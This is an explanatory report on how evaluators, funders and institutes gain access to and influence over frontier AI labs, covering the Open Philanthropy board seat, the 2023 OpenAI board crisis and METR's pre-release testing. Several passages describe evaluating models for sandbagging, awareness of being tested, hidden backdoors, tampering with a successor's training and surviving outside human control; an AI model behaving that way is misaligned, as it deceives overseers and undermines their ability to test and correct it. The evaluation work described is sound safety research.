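# What outside organisations gain from ties to frontier AI labs and government safety institutes

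## What outside organisations seek from AI labs and how ties form

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many other organisations do not train these models but care about what the labs do. They include non-profits that test models for dangerous behaviour, charitable funders, universities, contractors, companies that depend on the technology, and government safety institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Many of them try to build a continuing relationship with a lab or one of the institutes. These ties may be formal, such as a contract or a board seat, or may consist only of trust between a few individuals.

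Outside organisations seek ties to AI labs because a few companies hold the models, the training data and the knowledge of what comes next. Training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, far more than a university computer science department can support. The companies publish a good deal about their products, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that public material rarely shows the exact conditions of a safety test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Anyone who wants to know this usually has to ask the company.

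### Access, influence and information

Access means use of models, data, systems or staff that are unavailable to the public. Before releasing GPT-5, for instance, OpenAI gave outside testers early checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) also reports that testers in biology and cybersecurity tried models both with and without their safety restrictions.

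Influence is a change in what a lab or government does that would not have happened without the outside organisation. When OpenAI was preparing gpt-oss, a model that anyone could download and modify, it wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make the model through further training. The experiments were too expensive for most outsiders to repeat, so assessors spent several weeks reviewing OpenAI's methods instead. OpenAI reports that it changed the final procedure in response and gave reasons for rejecting the suggestions it turned down. Only OpenAI could know whether it would have made the same changes anyway, and almost every claim of influence has the same problem.

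An information advantage means knowing something relevant before others do, or knowing something they never learn. Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, outside the labs, estimated the size of this advantage in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026). His median guess was that the information from a job inside a frontier lab would be as useful to him as knowing now everything he would otherwise know 2.5 months later. The lab employees he asked gave similar answers.

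The 2.5-month figure is a guess by someone who talks to lab researchers all the time, and it is presumably higher for an organisation without such contacts. He thinks the most important part of the advantage is knowing how labs train models to behave as intended, what problems come up, and how colleagues react to evidence of trouble. Early news of capabilities matters less than it used to. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before release and kept its first reasoning model, o1, secret for about ten, but competition now pushes labs to release sooner. He expects the advantage to shrink for a while and then to grow, perhaps by a lot, if one lab pulls ahead by using its own AI for research and no longer needs to release its best models.

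An organisation can have any of these without the others. A tester who gets a model a few days before launch has access, but the launch may go ahead whatever the tests show, and the tester may learn nothing about the next model. Shlegeris gets good gossip about one lab from friends at another, which is information without access. *Outsiders should focus on specs/constitutions (among other things)* (2026) argues that outsiders can have influence without either, because labs publish the documents that set out how their models should behave, and anyone can read them and propose improvements.

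### Between employee and outsider

An employee's position at a lab combines separate attributes, and the lab can give outsiders only some of them, although people in the field often sort one another into those inside the labs and those outside.

Some of the advantages of working at an AI lab are practical. An employee may be able to open a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), watch its internal activity as it runs, and read the training data, safety results, incident reports and code. They may also see statistics on what users ask, or the conversations themselves. Employees have computing power, high limits on the number of requests they can send, internal research tools, and the newest AI agents to do some of the work. They hear which training techniques the company uses, what it will train next and when it plans to release it, and they might also hear if someone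 there were breaking the law. They have some influence over the company's decisions, since a researcher can write a memo that a decision-maker reads, argue against a release date, or in some cases change the training code directly.

Working at a lab also brings burdens. Employees sign confidentiality agreements and often own shares in the lab. Having friends there makes public criticism awkward, and some employees come to see the lab as part of their identity.

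Someone who has a few of these attributes but is not an employee is a partial insider. The standard example is third-party evaluators, organisations other than the developer that test its models or review its safety claims. METR, a non-profit that measures what frontier models can do on their own, is among the best known. The position is attractive because it can offer enough access to learn something and few enough burdens to talk about it. But an organisation may also take on the confidentiality and awkwardness and get little more access than a paying customer has.

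Employees do not have full access either. Labs keep some teams apart for secrecy, and Shlegeris estimates that being a technical employee closes more than half of the information gap between a researcher like himself and the chief executive, which still leaves a fair amount unknown. Transformer reports that some employees say they have little more access than academics. Particular people at each lab decide who gets access to what, so outsiders can negotiate over it.

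### How deep access goes

Researchers have worked out a fairly exact vocabulary for one attribute, access for testing. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish three depths of access in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

With black-box access, an evaluator sends prompts and reads the outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Black-box access may also include earlier checkpoints or a "helpful-only" version without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and the lab may switch off the classifiers, which are separate filters that block dangerous prompts and answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals and the ability to fine-tune it, which means training it further on the evaluator's own data. White-box access gives the evaluator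 full access to the model, including the ability to inspect and alter its internal states and retrain it towards any goal the evaluator chooses.

The differences matter most for rare behaviour. Suppose a model produces one particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator with black-box access who samples 1,000 answers has about a 90% chance of missing it (0.9999<sup>1,000</sup>). Grey-box access can include log-probabilities, which record how likely each next word was. The evaluator can add these up to calculate the probability of that exact wording directly. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that a refusal would otherwise hide. White-box methods help most with sandbagging, where a model performs below its real ability because it is being tested.

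Each deeper level of access also increases the lab's security risk. A skilled outsider can use log-probabilities to work out details of a model's size and design, and full access to the internals could at worst let someone steal the weights. Labs can reduce the risk by keeping the model on their own servers and having evaluators work on site or through a controlled interface.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks labs that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but doesn't specify what that means. To fill this gap, Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels that combine depth of access with information and time.

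| Level | Model access | Examples of information from the lab | Time | Standard in the EU Code, as the authors read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including checkpoints, helpful-only versions and chain of thought | The lab's standing instructions to the model; sensitive topics in the training data; design of the safety filters | At least 20 business days | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Grey-box: fine-tuning, log-probabilities, classifier responses | Detailed methods behind the lab's own tests; settings for tools and sampling | At least 20 business days | "The state of the art" |
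| AL3 | White-box | Breakdown of the training data; full internal test reports; filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" |

Even the lowest access level requires more than some evaluators were getting. Those who tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model, had at most a week. Charnock and colleagues also knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model, although they worked from public information and a lab may have allowed more in private. More access of one kind can't always make up for too little of another. Extensive documentation is of little use to someone with five days to read it, and it is unlikely to expose a backdoor (a concealed trigger for bad behaviour) that shows up only in the model's internals. The levels also don't measure influence, so an evaluator could have AL3 access to a model and still be ignored by the lab.

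### How ties form

Money is the most obvious way ties form, and it flows in both directions. A funder can give to a lab and ask for a say in return. Labs also pay evaluators. OpenAI offers all its third-party assessors compensation, in cash or free use of its models, though some decline it. The company says payment never depends on the result. The sums can be small. *AI labs can boost external safety research*, a list of what labs had done for outsiders in the GPT-4 era, records that Anthropic gave some researchers $1,000 in credits.

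Organisations without money can offer expertise that a lab lacks. The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' own industry body, considers outside assessment especially helpful in highly specialised or classified areas, where a developer may lack the data and knowledge. This favours groups with deep knowledge of a narrow subject. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has a test of practical virology knowledge that OpenAI used on its models. Outside organisations commonly start working with a lab by publishing a result on an openly available model and then asking to repeat the experiment on a closed one.

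Many of the other ties form through personal contacts. The GPT-4-era list shows that OpenAI shared GPT-4 with "a few safety researchers" before release. The only outsider it shows with deep access at Anthropic is a man listed only as Ryan. Lab employees mentor newcomers through MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and some of those newcomers later join the labs while their friends join evaluators or government. People who change jobs keep their contacts and some of their former employer's habits of thought. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for anyone who moves between a lab and an auditor, in either direction.

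Governments can also help ties form. A law or official code may oblige a lab to deal with evaluators it would never have sought out, and a public institute can offer knowledge that private groups are not allowed to hold. OpenAI and Anthropic have given AISI and CAISI several versions of their safety classifiers, along with documents on known weaknesses, so that the institutes could look for others.

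Finally, a tie may form because a lab needs others to believe what it says. Opportunities of this kind grew abruptly in the autumn of 2026. Two months earlier, independent evaluators had occupied "a relatively sleepy corner" of the industry, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). By October, the two leading labs had promised to take in some of them as embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work within the company with some of the access that employees have. Anthropic began with a team from METR. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed these agreements but judged that they fell short of what OpenAI's chief executive had pledged.

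### What the lab gets, and on what terms

One benefit for labs is better testing. An outsider with different methods may find a dangerous ability that the lab's own staff overlooked. With enough time, the outsider may also show that a model is less dangerous than it first appeared, which a company with a release date will value at least as much.

Trust is harder for a lab to produce by itself. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable, but that some of the relevant information would help attackers or competitors. An evaluator can read the secret material and publish a conclusion about it, which can earn the lab some public confidence without full disclosure. In exchange, the lab risks leaks, gives up staff time and may have to delay a release.

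Labs have often used contracts to protect themselves. OpenAI's assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and in 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its terms. Assessors may use their results for non-commercial research if they submit the work to OpenAI and get written approval before publication. Confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models, the assessor's own work product, and the terms of the agreement. These terms amount to a publication veto, because OpenAI can stop an outside report altogether. OpenAI describes the review as a check on confidentiality and accuracy, and it names reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular that were published afterwards. Those reports show that OpenAI approves some work, but not how much it has blocked, if any.

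A right to redact is weaker than a right to approve publication, because the lab can remove confidential passages but cannot block the report. Anthropic now uses both arrangements. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch, only evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need permission to publish.

### Whether to seek a tie at all

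People who favour close ties point to what outsiders cannot see. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the strongest version of this case: "Meaningful external testing requires embedded evaluators with employee-equivalent access." Labs use their models internally long before release, and a model with bad aims could do harm then, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Much also depends on how the company monitors its systems and responds when something looks wrong. A test of the finished model shortly before launch covers none of this. Apollo is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument does not depend on who makes it. Brundage and colleagues reach a similar view from the experience of other industries, where companies "checking their own homework" have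 a poor record.

Opponents worry about dependence, especially financial dependence. "Who is paying for these companies to do their work?" Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in an interview with CNBC. Control over access may matter just as much. An evaluator that needs access to the same lab's next model has a reason to phrase its findings gently, even if nobody at the lab asks it to. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that researchers and evaluators had voiced concern, before the arrangement was announced, that labs could sway reviews by limiting publication and controlling sensitive information. Brundage and colleagues, who want more access, acknowledge that developers "can substantially influence the timing, scope, and publication" of assessments that use non-public information.

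The harshest critics think the tie itself does damage. They see it as safety-washing, arguing that a respected partner makes a lab look responsible, which helps it recruit idealistic researchers and win over politicians and customers, whatever the partner finds.

Defenders reply that organisations lose less access by criticising labs openly than people fear, and that a partial insider who stops criticising gives up their main advantage over an employee. This may be right, but the evidence on either side is mostly anecdotal because few organisations write down what they conceded to get access. The case for ties is also weaker for some purposes than for others. Testing an unreleased model requires the lab's cooperation, whereas Shlegeris believes he already has "enough knowledge as an outsider to make reasonable decisions".

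General argument will not settle the matter, since the answer depends on what particular organisations got and what they gave up. Three questions bring that out:

1. *What did the organisation get from the tie that others lacked?* A week with a model that the public will have the week after is worth something, but much less than sight of incident reports that the lab will never publish.
2. *Did the tie survive a change of staff, model or government?* Trust between two people can end when one of them changes jobs. A contract to test one model gives no right to test the next, and a new government can rewrite an institute's instructions.
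3. *Could the organisation publish what it learned, or act on it?* Under a publication veto the lab decides whether anyone else hears of a finding. An organisation may still be able to act in private, by pressing the lab to delay a release or by warning a government, if its agreement allows even that.

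## A funder on the board: Open Philanthropy and OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving, announced a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, at $10 million a year for three years. Most of the funder's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. OpenAI was then a non-profit little more than a year old. Under the same agreement, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Directors can dismiss a chief executive, so a board seat gives an outsider about as much formal power over a lab as anyone can get.

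### What the funder wanted

Open Philanthropy cared more about the partnership with OpenAI than about what the money would pay for. OpenAI had approached it about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed general support together with a board seat. It wrote in *OpenAI General Support* (2017), its explanation of the decision, that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership".

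Open Philanthropy reasoned that a few industrial labs, which were advancing the state of the art and employed the best researchers, would probably shape how the world dealt with AI powerful enough to transform society. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind best fitted this description. If such AI arrived within 20 years, it thought OpenAI would probably matter far more than any group that worked only on reducing risk. It also found it very hard to plan more than ten years ahead, so it preferred to be close to an important lab and react to events rather than commit to one line of research.

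Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week for staff and other meetings. He and one other director would oversee its safety and governance work. He expected to argue for research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), serious analysis of future policy problems, and good basic research. Open Philanthropy hoped to learn about the field, get to know its leading researchers, and make AI safety a more respectable subject to work on.

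Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The disclosure was frank, but Open Philanthropy did not discuss a problem it raises. The funder had picked out OpenAI and DeepMind largely on the views of its technical advisers, at least two of whom worked at OpenAI.

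Hoffman (2017) criticised the grant early on in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. By his count, it was larger than all the funder's other AI safety grants combined. If $30 million was not a meaningful sum to OpenAI, he reasoned, OpenAI must have been getting something else from the deal, most obviously an endorsement. But the sum does look meaningful, since Elon Musk, the main early donor, put in only about $38 million, according to PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* (2026). OpenAI could still have wanted both the money and the endorsement it gained from a funder known for worrying about AI risk.

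### The seat after 2019

Karnofsky was still a director in 2019, when OpenAI set up a for-profit company that could take money from investors but remained under the control of the non-profit's board. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year. Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) puts Microsoft's total investment at $13 billion, more than 400 times the Open Philanthropy grant. The grant bought no shares, so the comparison doesn't measure returns, but it shows how quickly Open Philanthropy's money stopped mattering to OpenAI. By April 2026 investors valued the company at $852 billion.

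Fortune (2023), whose reporters had seen documents on Microsoft's latest investment, wrote that OpenAI would effectively hand over control to Microsoft until OpenAI had repaid the capital and more. This overstated Microsoft's legal power, because the non-profit's directors could still dismiss the chief executive, but it was roughly right about whom OpenAI could least risk upsetting.

Karnofsky left the board in the autumn of 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest. Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped found Anthropic, a direct competitor, with her brother Dario. OpenAI did not announce his departure at the time. Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* uses archived web pages to show that his name disappeared from the list of directors between October and November.

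Helen Toner had joined in September. OpenAI (2021) introduced her as director of strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, and said that she had worked at Open Philanthropy. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised her "emphasis on safety".

Accounts differ on whether Toner inherited a seat that belonged to the funder. Loeber thought the seat appeared permanent and that Karnofsky had picked her to fill it. A reader replied under his timeline that the deal had covered only three years, so Karnofsky could have nominated a successor but not imposed one. The reply is more plausible, since Karnofsky has described the arrangement as a seat for a few years. Toner therefore sat on the board as an individual. She had strong links to the funder, which had also paid for nearly all of CSET, but Open Philanthropy had no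 right to replace her if she left.

### What the directors knew

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," Toner said in a podcast interview that Fortune (2024) reported. She accused Altman of withholding information from the board for years and in some cases of "outright lying". The transcript *Helen Toner ex OpenAI board member we learned about ChatGPT* contains her other examples. She said Altman had not told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. She also said he had several times given directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes.

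Toner repeated the ChatGPT story under oath in 2026, in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Robertson and Lopatto (2026) reported from the trial that the lack of notice had not surprised her, because she was "used to the board not being very informed". If she is right, her board seat gave her less inside information about OpenAI's most important product than an ordinary job there would have.

Some of this has support from inside the company. *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, said in recorded testimony that Altman told one person one thing and another person the opposite. But the setting was hostile. *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (Axios, 2026) reports that Musk's lawyers used evidence from Murati, Toner and others to attack Altman's credibility, and that Altman testified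 that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and profit from it.

### November 2023

Relations between Toner and Altman broke down over a research paper. In October 2023 she and her co-authors at CSET argued that ChatGPT's release had pushed competitors such as Google to rush out their own products. Altman told her that the paper had harmed OpenAI and then looked for support to remove her from the board, according to Inc.'s *OpenAI Ex-Board Member Speaks–Barely–About Altman Firing*. The Decoder reports an allegation that he met directors one at a time and played their statements off against each other.

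The move against Altman began with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director. Toner testified that he had approached her with serious concerns about Altman's honesty. On 17 November four of the six directors (Sutskever, Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo) dismissed Altman. They stated publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board (Fortune, 2023). They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chair.

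Brockman resigned from the company the same day. Hundreds of employees signed a letter demanding that both men return. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, publicly backed Altman and offered him a research team at Microsoft. The directors gave little explanation for their decision. Toner later said that employees got behind Altman because they had heard of only two possible outcomes, his return with a new board or the destruction of OpenAI. *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks*, a commentary on that interview, is broadly sympathetic to her but finds the lack of preparation baffling, since the directors had talked for weeks without a leak and could have asked the executives who had complained to go on the record.

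On 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats, and only D'Angelo stayed. Sutskever had already said that he regretted his part in removing Altman. Toner said afterwards that a company lawyer had tried to intimidate her during the crisis (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members*).

### The outside review

OpenAI (2023) announced that two of the new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, had chosen the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings, which partly supported each side.

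WilmerHale concluded that the old board's public statement accurately described its decision and reasons, and that the directors acted within their "broad discretion". It found that they believed removing Altman would ease internal management problems, but that they acted in a hurry, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. The firm also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal". It said the removal resulted from a loss of trust and had nothing to do with product safety, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors and customers. The new board declared full confidence in Altman. Taylor, its chair, added that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

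The finding about safety mostly doesn't rebut Toner, though people have read it that way. She too has said that the issue was trust. A director can think that a product is safe enough and still object to false information about how the company checks it. The summary doesn't settle whether her specific examples are true, and OpenAI did not publish the report itself. According to The Decoder, Toner and McCauley have complained that the company had not shared the report even with its own staff.

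### Did the seat buy influence?

Few decisions can be traced to Open Philanthropy's board seat. Toner's appointment is probably one, if Karnofsky did propose her. Defenders of the grant say he made room for safety and governance in the board's discussions, and that it led to real changes inside OpenAI that confidentiality agreements prevent them from describing. This may be true, but outsiders can't check it.

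The dismissal of Altman is the largest decision on the list, but there is no sign that Open Philanthropy directed anyone involved. Loeber objected that Toner and McCauley both advised the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that Open Philanthropy mostly funded. D'Angelo also sat on the board of Asana, Moskovitz's software company. At most, then, three of the four board members who voted for the dismissal had some connection to the funder or its main donor. The fourth, Sutskever, had started the effort to remove Altman.

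Chance also played a part. The board had nine members at the start of 2023, but three left within months, which reduced the votes needed for a majority from five to four. Willison, in *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*, quotes New York Times reporting that the remaining directors had been fighting over whom to appoint.

On the other hand, OpenAI launched ChatGPT without telling Toner, and she lost her seat when it brought Altman back. The same New York Times report describes an earlier attempt to remove Altman, in which the senior scientist who left to form Anthropic went to the board with other researchers. It failed even though Karnofsky was a director at the time and had close personal ties to Anthropic's founders. The for-profit company of 2019 and the Microsoft deals aren't evidence either way, because it is unclear whether Karnofsky or Toner opposed them.

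The board had the legal power to carry out the dismissal, as WilmerHale confirmed. But to make it last, the directors also needed good information and either the support of the staff or a public case strong enough to win it, and they had little of any of these. Because Microsoft could offer the employees jobs, the directors might have kept control of a non-profit whose researchers had left. Open Philanthropy could not help at that point. Its last scheduled payment was years in the past, and its grant was trivial next to Microsoft's funding.

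### Paid policy staff in Washington

Open Philanthropy was also spending heavily on AI policy in Washington, and critics suspected that this helped the labs it had ties to. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published by Politico a few weeks before the board crisis, detailed the spending. In 2022 the funder set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that pays the salaries of technology specialists in government. Fellows worked in the offices of several senators drafting AI legislation and at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. One had come to the Senate directly from OpenAI. Open Philanthropy had also given CSET $55 million before CSET launched in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021.

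The dispute centred on a Senate proposal to require a licence for work on advanced AI. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that the requirement would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic because only a few companies could meet it. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and one of Open Philanthropy's senior staff sat on the company's board. Raji also feared that talk of future catastrophe would distract from harms AI was already causing, such as bias and misinformation. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest because fellows might draft laws in which their backers had a stake.

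Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that rules for the most powerful models would impose costs especially on companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, and so would help smaller developers of less dangerous systems. He described the 2017 grant as support for safety work and "not an equity investment". Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the organisation did not screen applicants for their views on long-term risk or steer them to particular offices.

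Critics have the stronger case on disclosure. In a 2022 document, Open Philanthropy invited candidates who shared its interest in catastrophic risks, although it also said it valued a range of views. Zwetsloot would not say how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. The claim that the labs benefited is weaker. Altman favoured licensing, but Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". The investigation established where fellows worked and who paid them, but it did not show that any of them changed a bill in a lab's favour.

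### Later judgements and the three questions

Karnofsky discussed the grant in early 2023 in *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast. He said the seat was meant to help with OpenAI's governance at an important early stage, and he accepted that faster progress in AI is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. Critics think the grant contributed to that faster progress. Defenders answer that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, and perhaps turned to investors sooner. OpenAI probably would have survived without the grant, but that doesn't show the seat was worth $30 million. In 2017 Open Philanthropy planned a full review after three years to assess whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did. If the review took place, Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published it.

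Toner said in November 2026 that she would "of course" vote the same way again, and that the situation is bad if the future depends on one person being trustworthy, according to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026). In an interview with the Swiss broadcaster SRF, *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, Toner, who now leads CSET, called for companies to disclose more and for independent auditors to check whether they do what they claim. Such an auditor could have told the old board whether the information it received about safety was accurate.

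Open Philanthropy got what others lacked: a vote on OpenAI's board, regular contact with its staff and a role in overseeing safety work, at a time when almost nobody outside the field was paying attention. These benefits were most valuable in the first few years. Toner's experience suggests that by late 2022 a director could count on hearing only what management chose to pass on.

*Did the tie survive?* The board seat survived OpenAI's 2019 restructuring, but Open Philanthropy's claim to it had ended by the time Karnofsky left. The personal relationships lasted much longer. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its safety policy (Fortune, 2025). Christiano, his former housemate, led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later advised the US government's CAISI. In September 2026 he returned to OpenAI as a director of the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and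 a member of its safety committee. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) also placed him on the company's board, but the OpenAI Foundation says he is only a non-voting observer there. Nothing connects his appointment to the 2017 grant.

Toner could act on what she learned as a board member, and did so by voting to remove Altman, but it was harder for her to speak about it publicly. In the week when employees and investors were choosing sides, the board told them little more than that Altman had not been consistently candid. In her first interview after leaving the board, Toner declined to describe her dealings with him. She gave her main examples in public in May 2024, six months after the vote, but said she could not share them all.

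## Testing models before release: METR from 2022 to mid-2026

Paul Christiano, one of the two OpenAI researchers who advised Open Philanthropy on its 2017 grant, left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit. In 2022 a team there began testing whether language models could act dangerously on their own, for example by copying themselves to new computers or acquiring money. The team was called ARC Evals and was led by Beth Barnes, who had also worked at OpenAI. In December 2023 it became an independent non-profit, according to *Updates*, its dated list of posts, and took the name METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research).

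### First tests and a gap in access

In August 2022, about seven months before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI started recruiting outside experts to probe the model. Those it gave access included ARC Evals, which also tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude in the same period. ARC Evals had almost no track record, so personal acquaintance probably helped. Christiano and Barnes had former colleagues at OpenAI, and Christiano's old housemate Dario Amodei was by then running Anthropic.

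ARC Evals had limited access to GPT-4. It could prompt several versions of the model but could not fine-tune any of them, and it never had the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgement would require testing the final model, with fine-tuning. The work was also covered by confidentiality agreements. ARC Evals had no right to tell anyone outside the labs what it found, and there was no formal expectation that its findings would affect the decision to release.

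AI Lab Watch, a blog about the labs' safety practices, reviewed the public record in 2024 and concluded that METR seemed to have had no special access since the first half of 2023, although many people in AI safety thought it was close to the labs and routinely saw their models early. The review could have missed a private arrangement, but METR's own account was similar. METR said that it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude, that the tests were informal pilots, and that it had no formal arrangement with any lab, although it wanted one. It also worried about safety-washing, because people might assume it would raise the alarm if a lab did something dangerous, even though it lacked the access to notice and the right to speak about it.

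METR admitted it was short of staff and could not promise to test every major model at short notice, but it thought the labs' reluctance to share was the bigger obstacle. Anthropic said it had needed to provide a lot of scientific and engineering support to work with METR.

METR's most widely influential work may date from this gap. In September 2023 it described the basic components of responsible scaling policies, under which a lab commits in advance to stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. METR says many developers have since adopted policies built on this idea. The early pilots may have helped METR think of the idea, but it did not need access to an unreleased model to publish it.

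### The return of access

Access had begun to return by September 2024. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, compiles the testing times that labs and evaluators have made public. An AI model did most of the research and miclchen only spot-checked it, but the entries quote METR's reports and the system cards, or safety documents, that labs publish with new models. METR had access to OpenAI's o1-preview for six days before its tests ended, and to an early checkpoint of GPT-4.5 for seven days in February 2025. It did most of its work on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week.

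The tests that followed were mostly longer, and OpenAI began to supply information as well as models.

| Model (date of METR's report) | Time for testing | Kind of access | Who approved METR's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (April 2025) | 15 days by OpenAI's count, three weeks by METR's | Pre-release model | OpenAI, under its general policy for assessors |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Three weeks | Pre-release model; reasoning text in some tests; OpenAI's answers to METR's questions | OpenAI |
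| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | Two weeks | Two checkpoints; reasoning text; OpenAI's answers to METR's questions | OpenAI's communications and legal staff |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | Not stated | Final checkpoint; a "railfree" version; reasoning text; updated answers to a questionnaire | OpenAI's communications and legal staff |

The two figures for o3 agree if OpenAI counted working days. All the periods in the table are shorter than the 20 business days that the EU's Code of Practice treats as appropriate for most serious risks. In September 2026, METR published a summary of the pre-release test of Claude Opus 5.5 that it ran in partnership with Anthropic.

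An evaluator can also lose much of the official testing period to events at the lab. METR published a diary of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming. METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November 2025 and a second on 7 November. On 11 November OpenAI told METR to treat the second as final. The next day it warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally repeat its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November and published its report on 19 November. Apart from some work on the early checkpoint, METR collected all the results in the report after the warning, in a week at most.

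### What a four-week lead was worth

GPT-5 is the best-documented case of METR knowing something before the public did. METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, 28 days before OpenAI released the model on 7 August, and had preliminary results six days before the release. Shlegeris estimated that a job inside a frontier lab gives about 2.5 months of advance knowledge. METR's lead was a little over a third of that and covered one model, whereas an employee also hears about training methods, plans and problems.

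Barnes said in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that this evaluation was more meaningful than earlier ones because of "increased access (plus improved evals science)". OpenAI summarised the work in its system card for GPT-5. METR used another AI model to search the reasoning text from 789 test runs for signs that GPT-5 was underperforming on purpose, and found no clear evidence. METR's staff also read some of the text themselves and saw that GPT-5 sometimes reasoned about being in a test, which a paying customer who saw only the model's answers could have missed. In one run it correctly named the METR task it was working on.

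METR also sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions that tests cannot answer, such as whether OpenAI had trained the model in a way that would encourage it to hide its reasoning, and whether OpenAI knew of any results that contradicted METR's. The answers made METR more confident in its conclusion that GPT-5 was unlikely to speed up AI research more than tenfold, sabotage AI development or survive on its own outside human control. But METR had to trust that the answers were true. It used a similar checklist for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and noted in its report on that model that it had assumed OpenAI's answers were true without verifying them.

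During those 28 days, METR could do little with its knowledge except work on the evaluation and talk to OpenAI. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 forbid assessors from disclosing confidential information or using it for anything but their work for the company. If METR had signed the same terms, it could not have warned a government, briefed a donor or used the results in a public forecast. Under one excerpt, researchers may later publish non-commercial work based on the public version of a model, and other information stops being confidential after two years unless it is a trade secret.

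METR published its report on the day of the launch, so the public got an independent assessment with the model instead of weeks later, and METR's findings came out when most people were paying attention. Both benefits depended on OpenAI's consent. METR described the terms in a footnote to the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report. It had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. Still, OpenAI "would have had the legal right to block" any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

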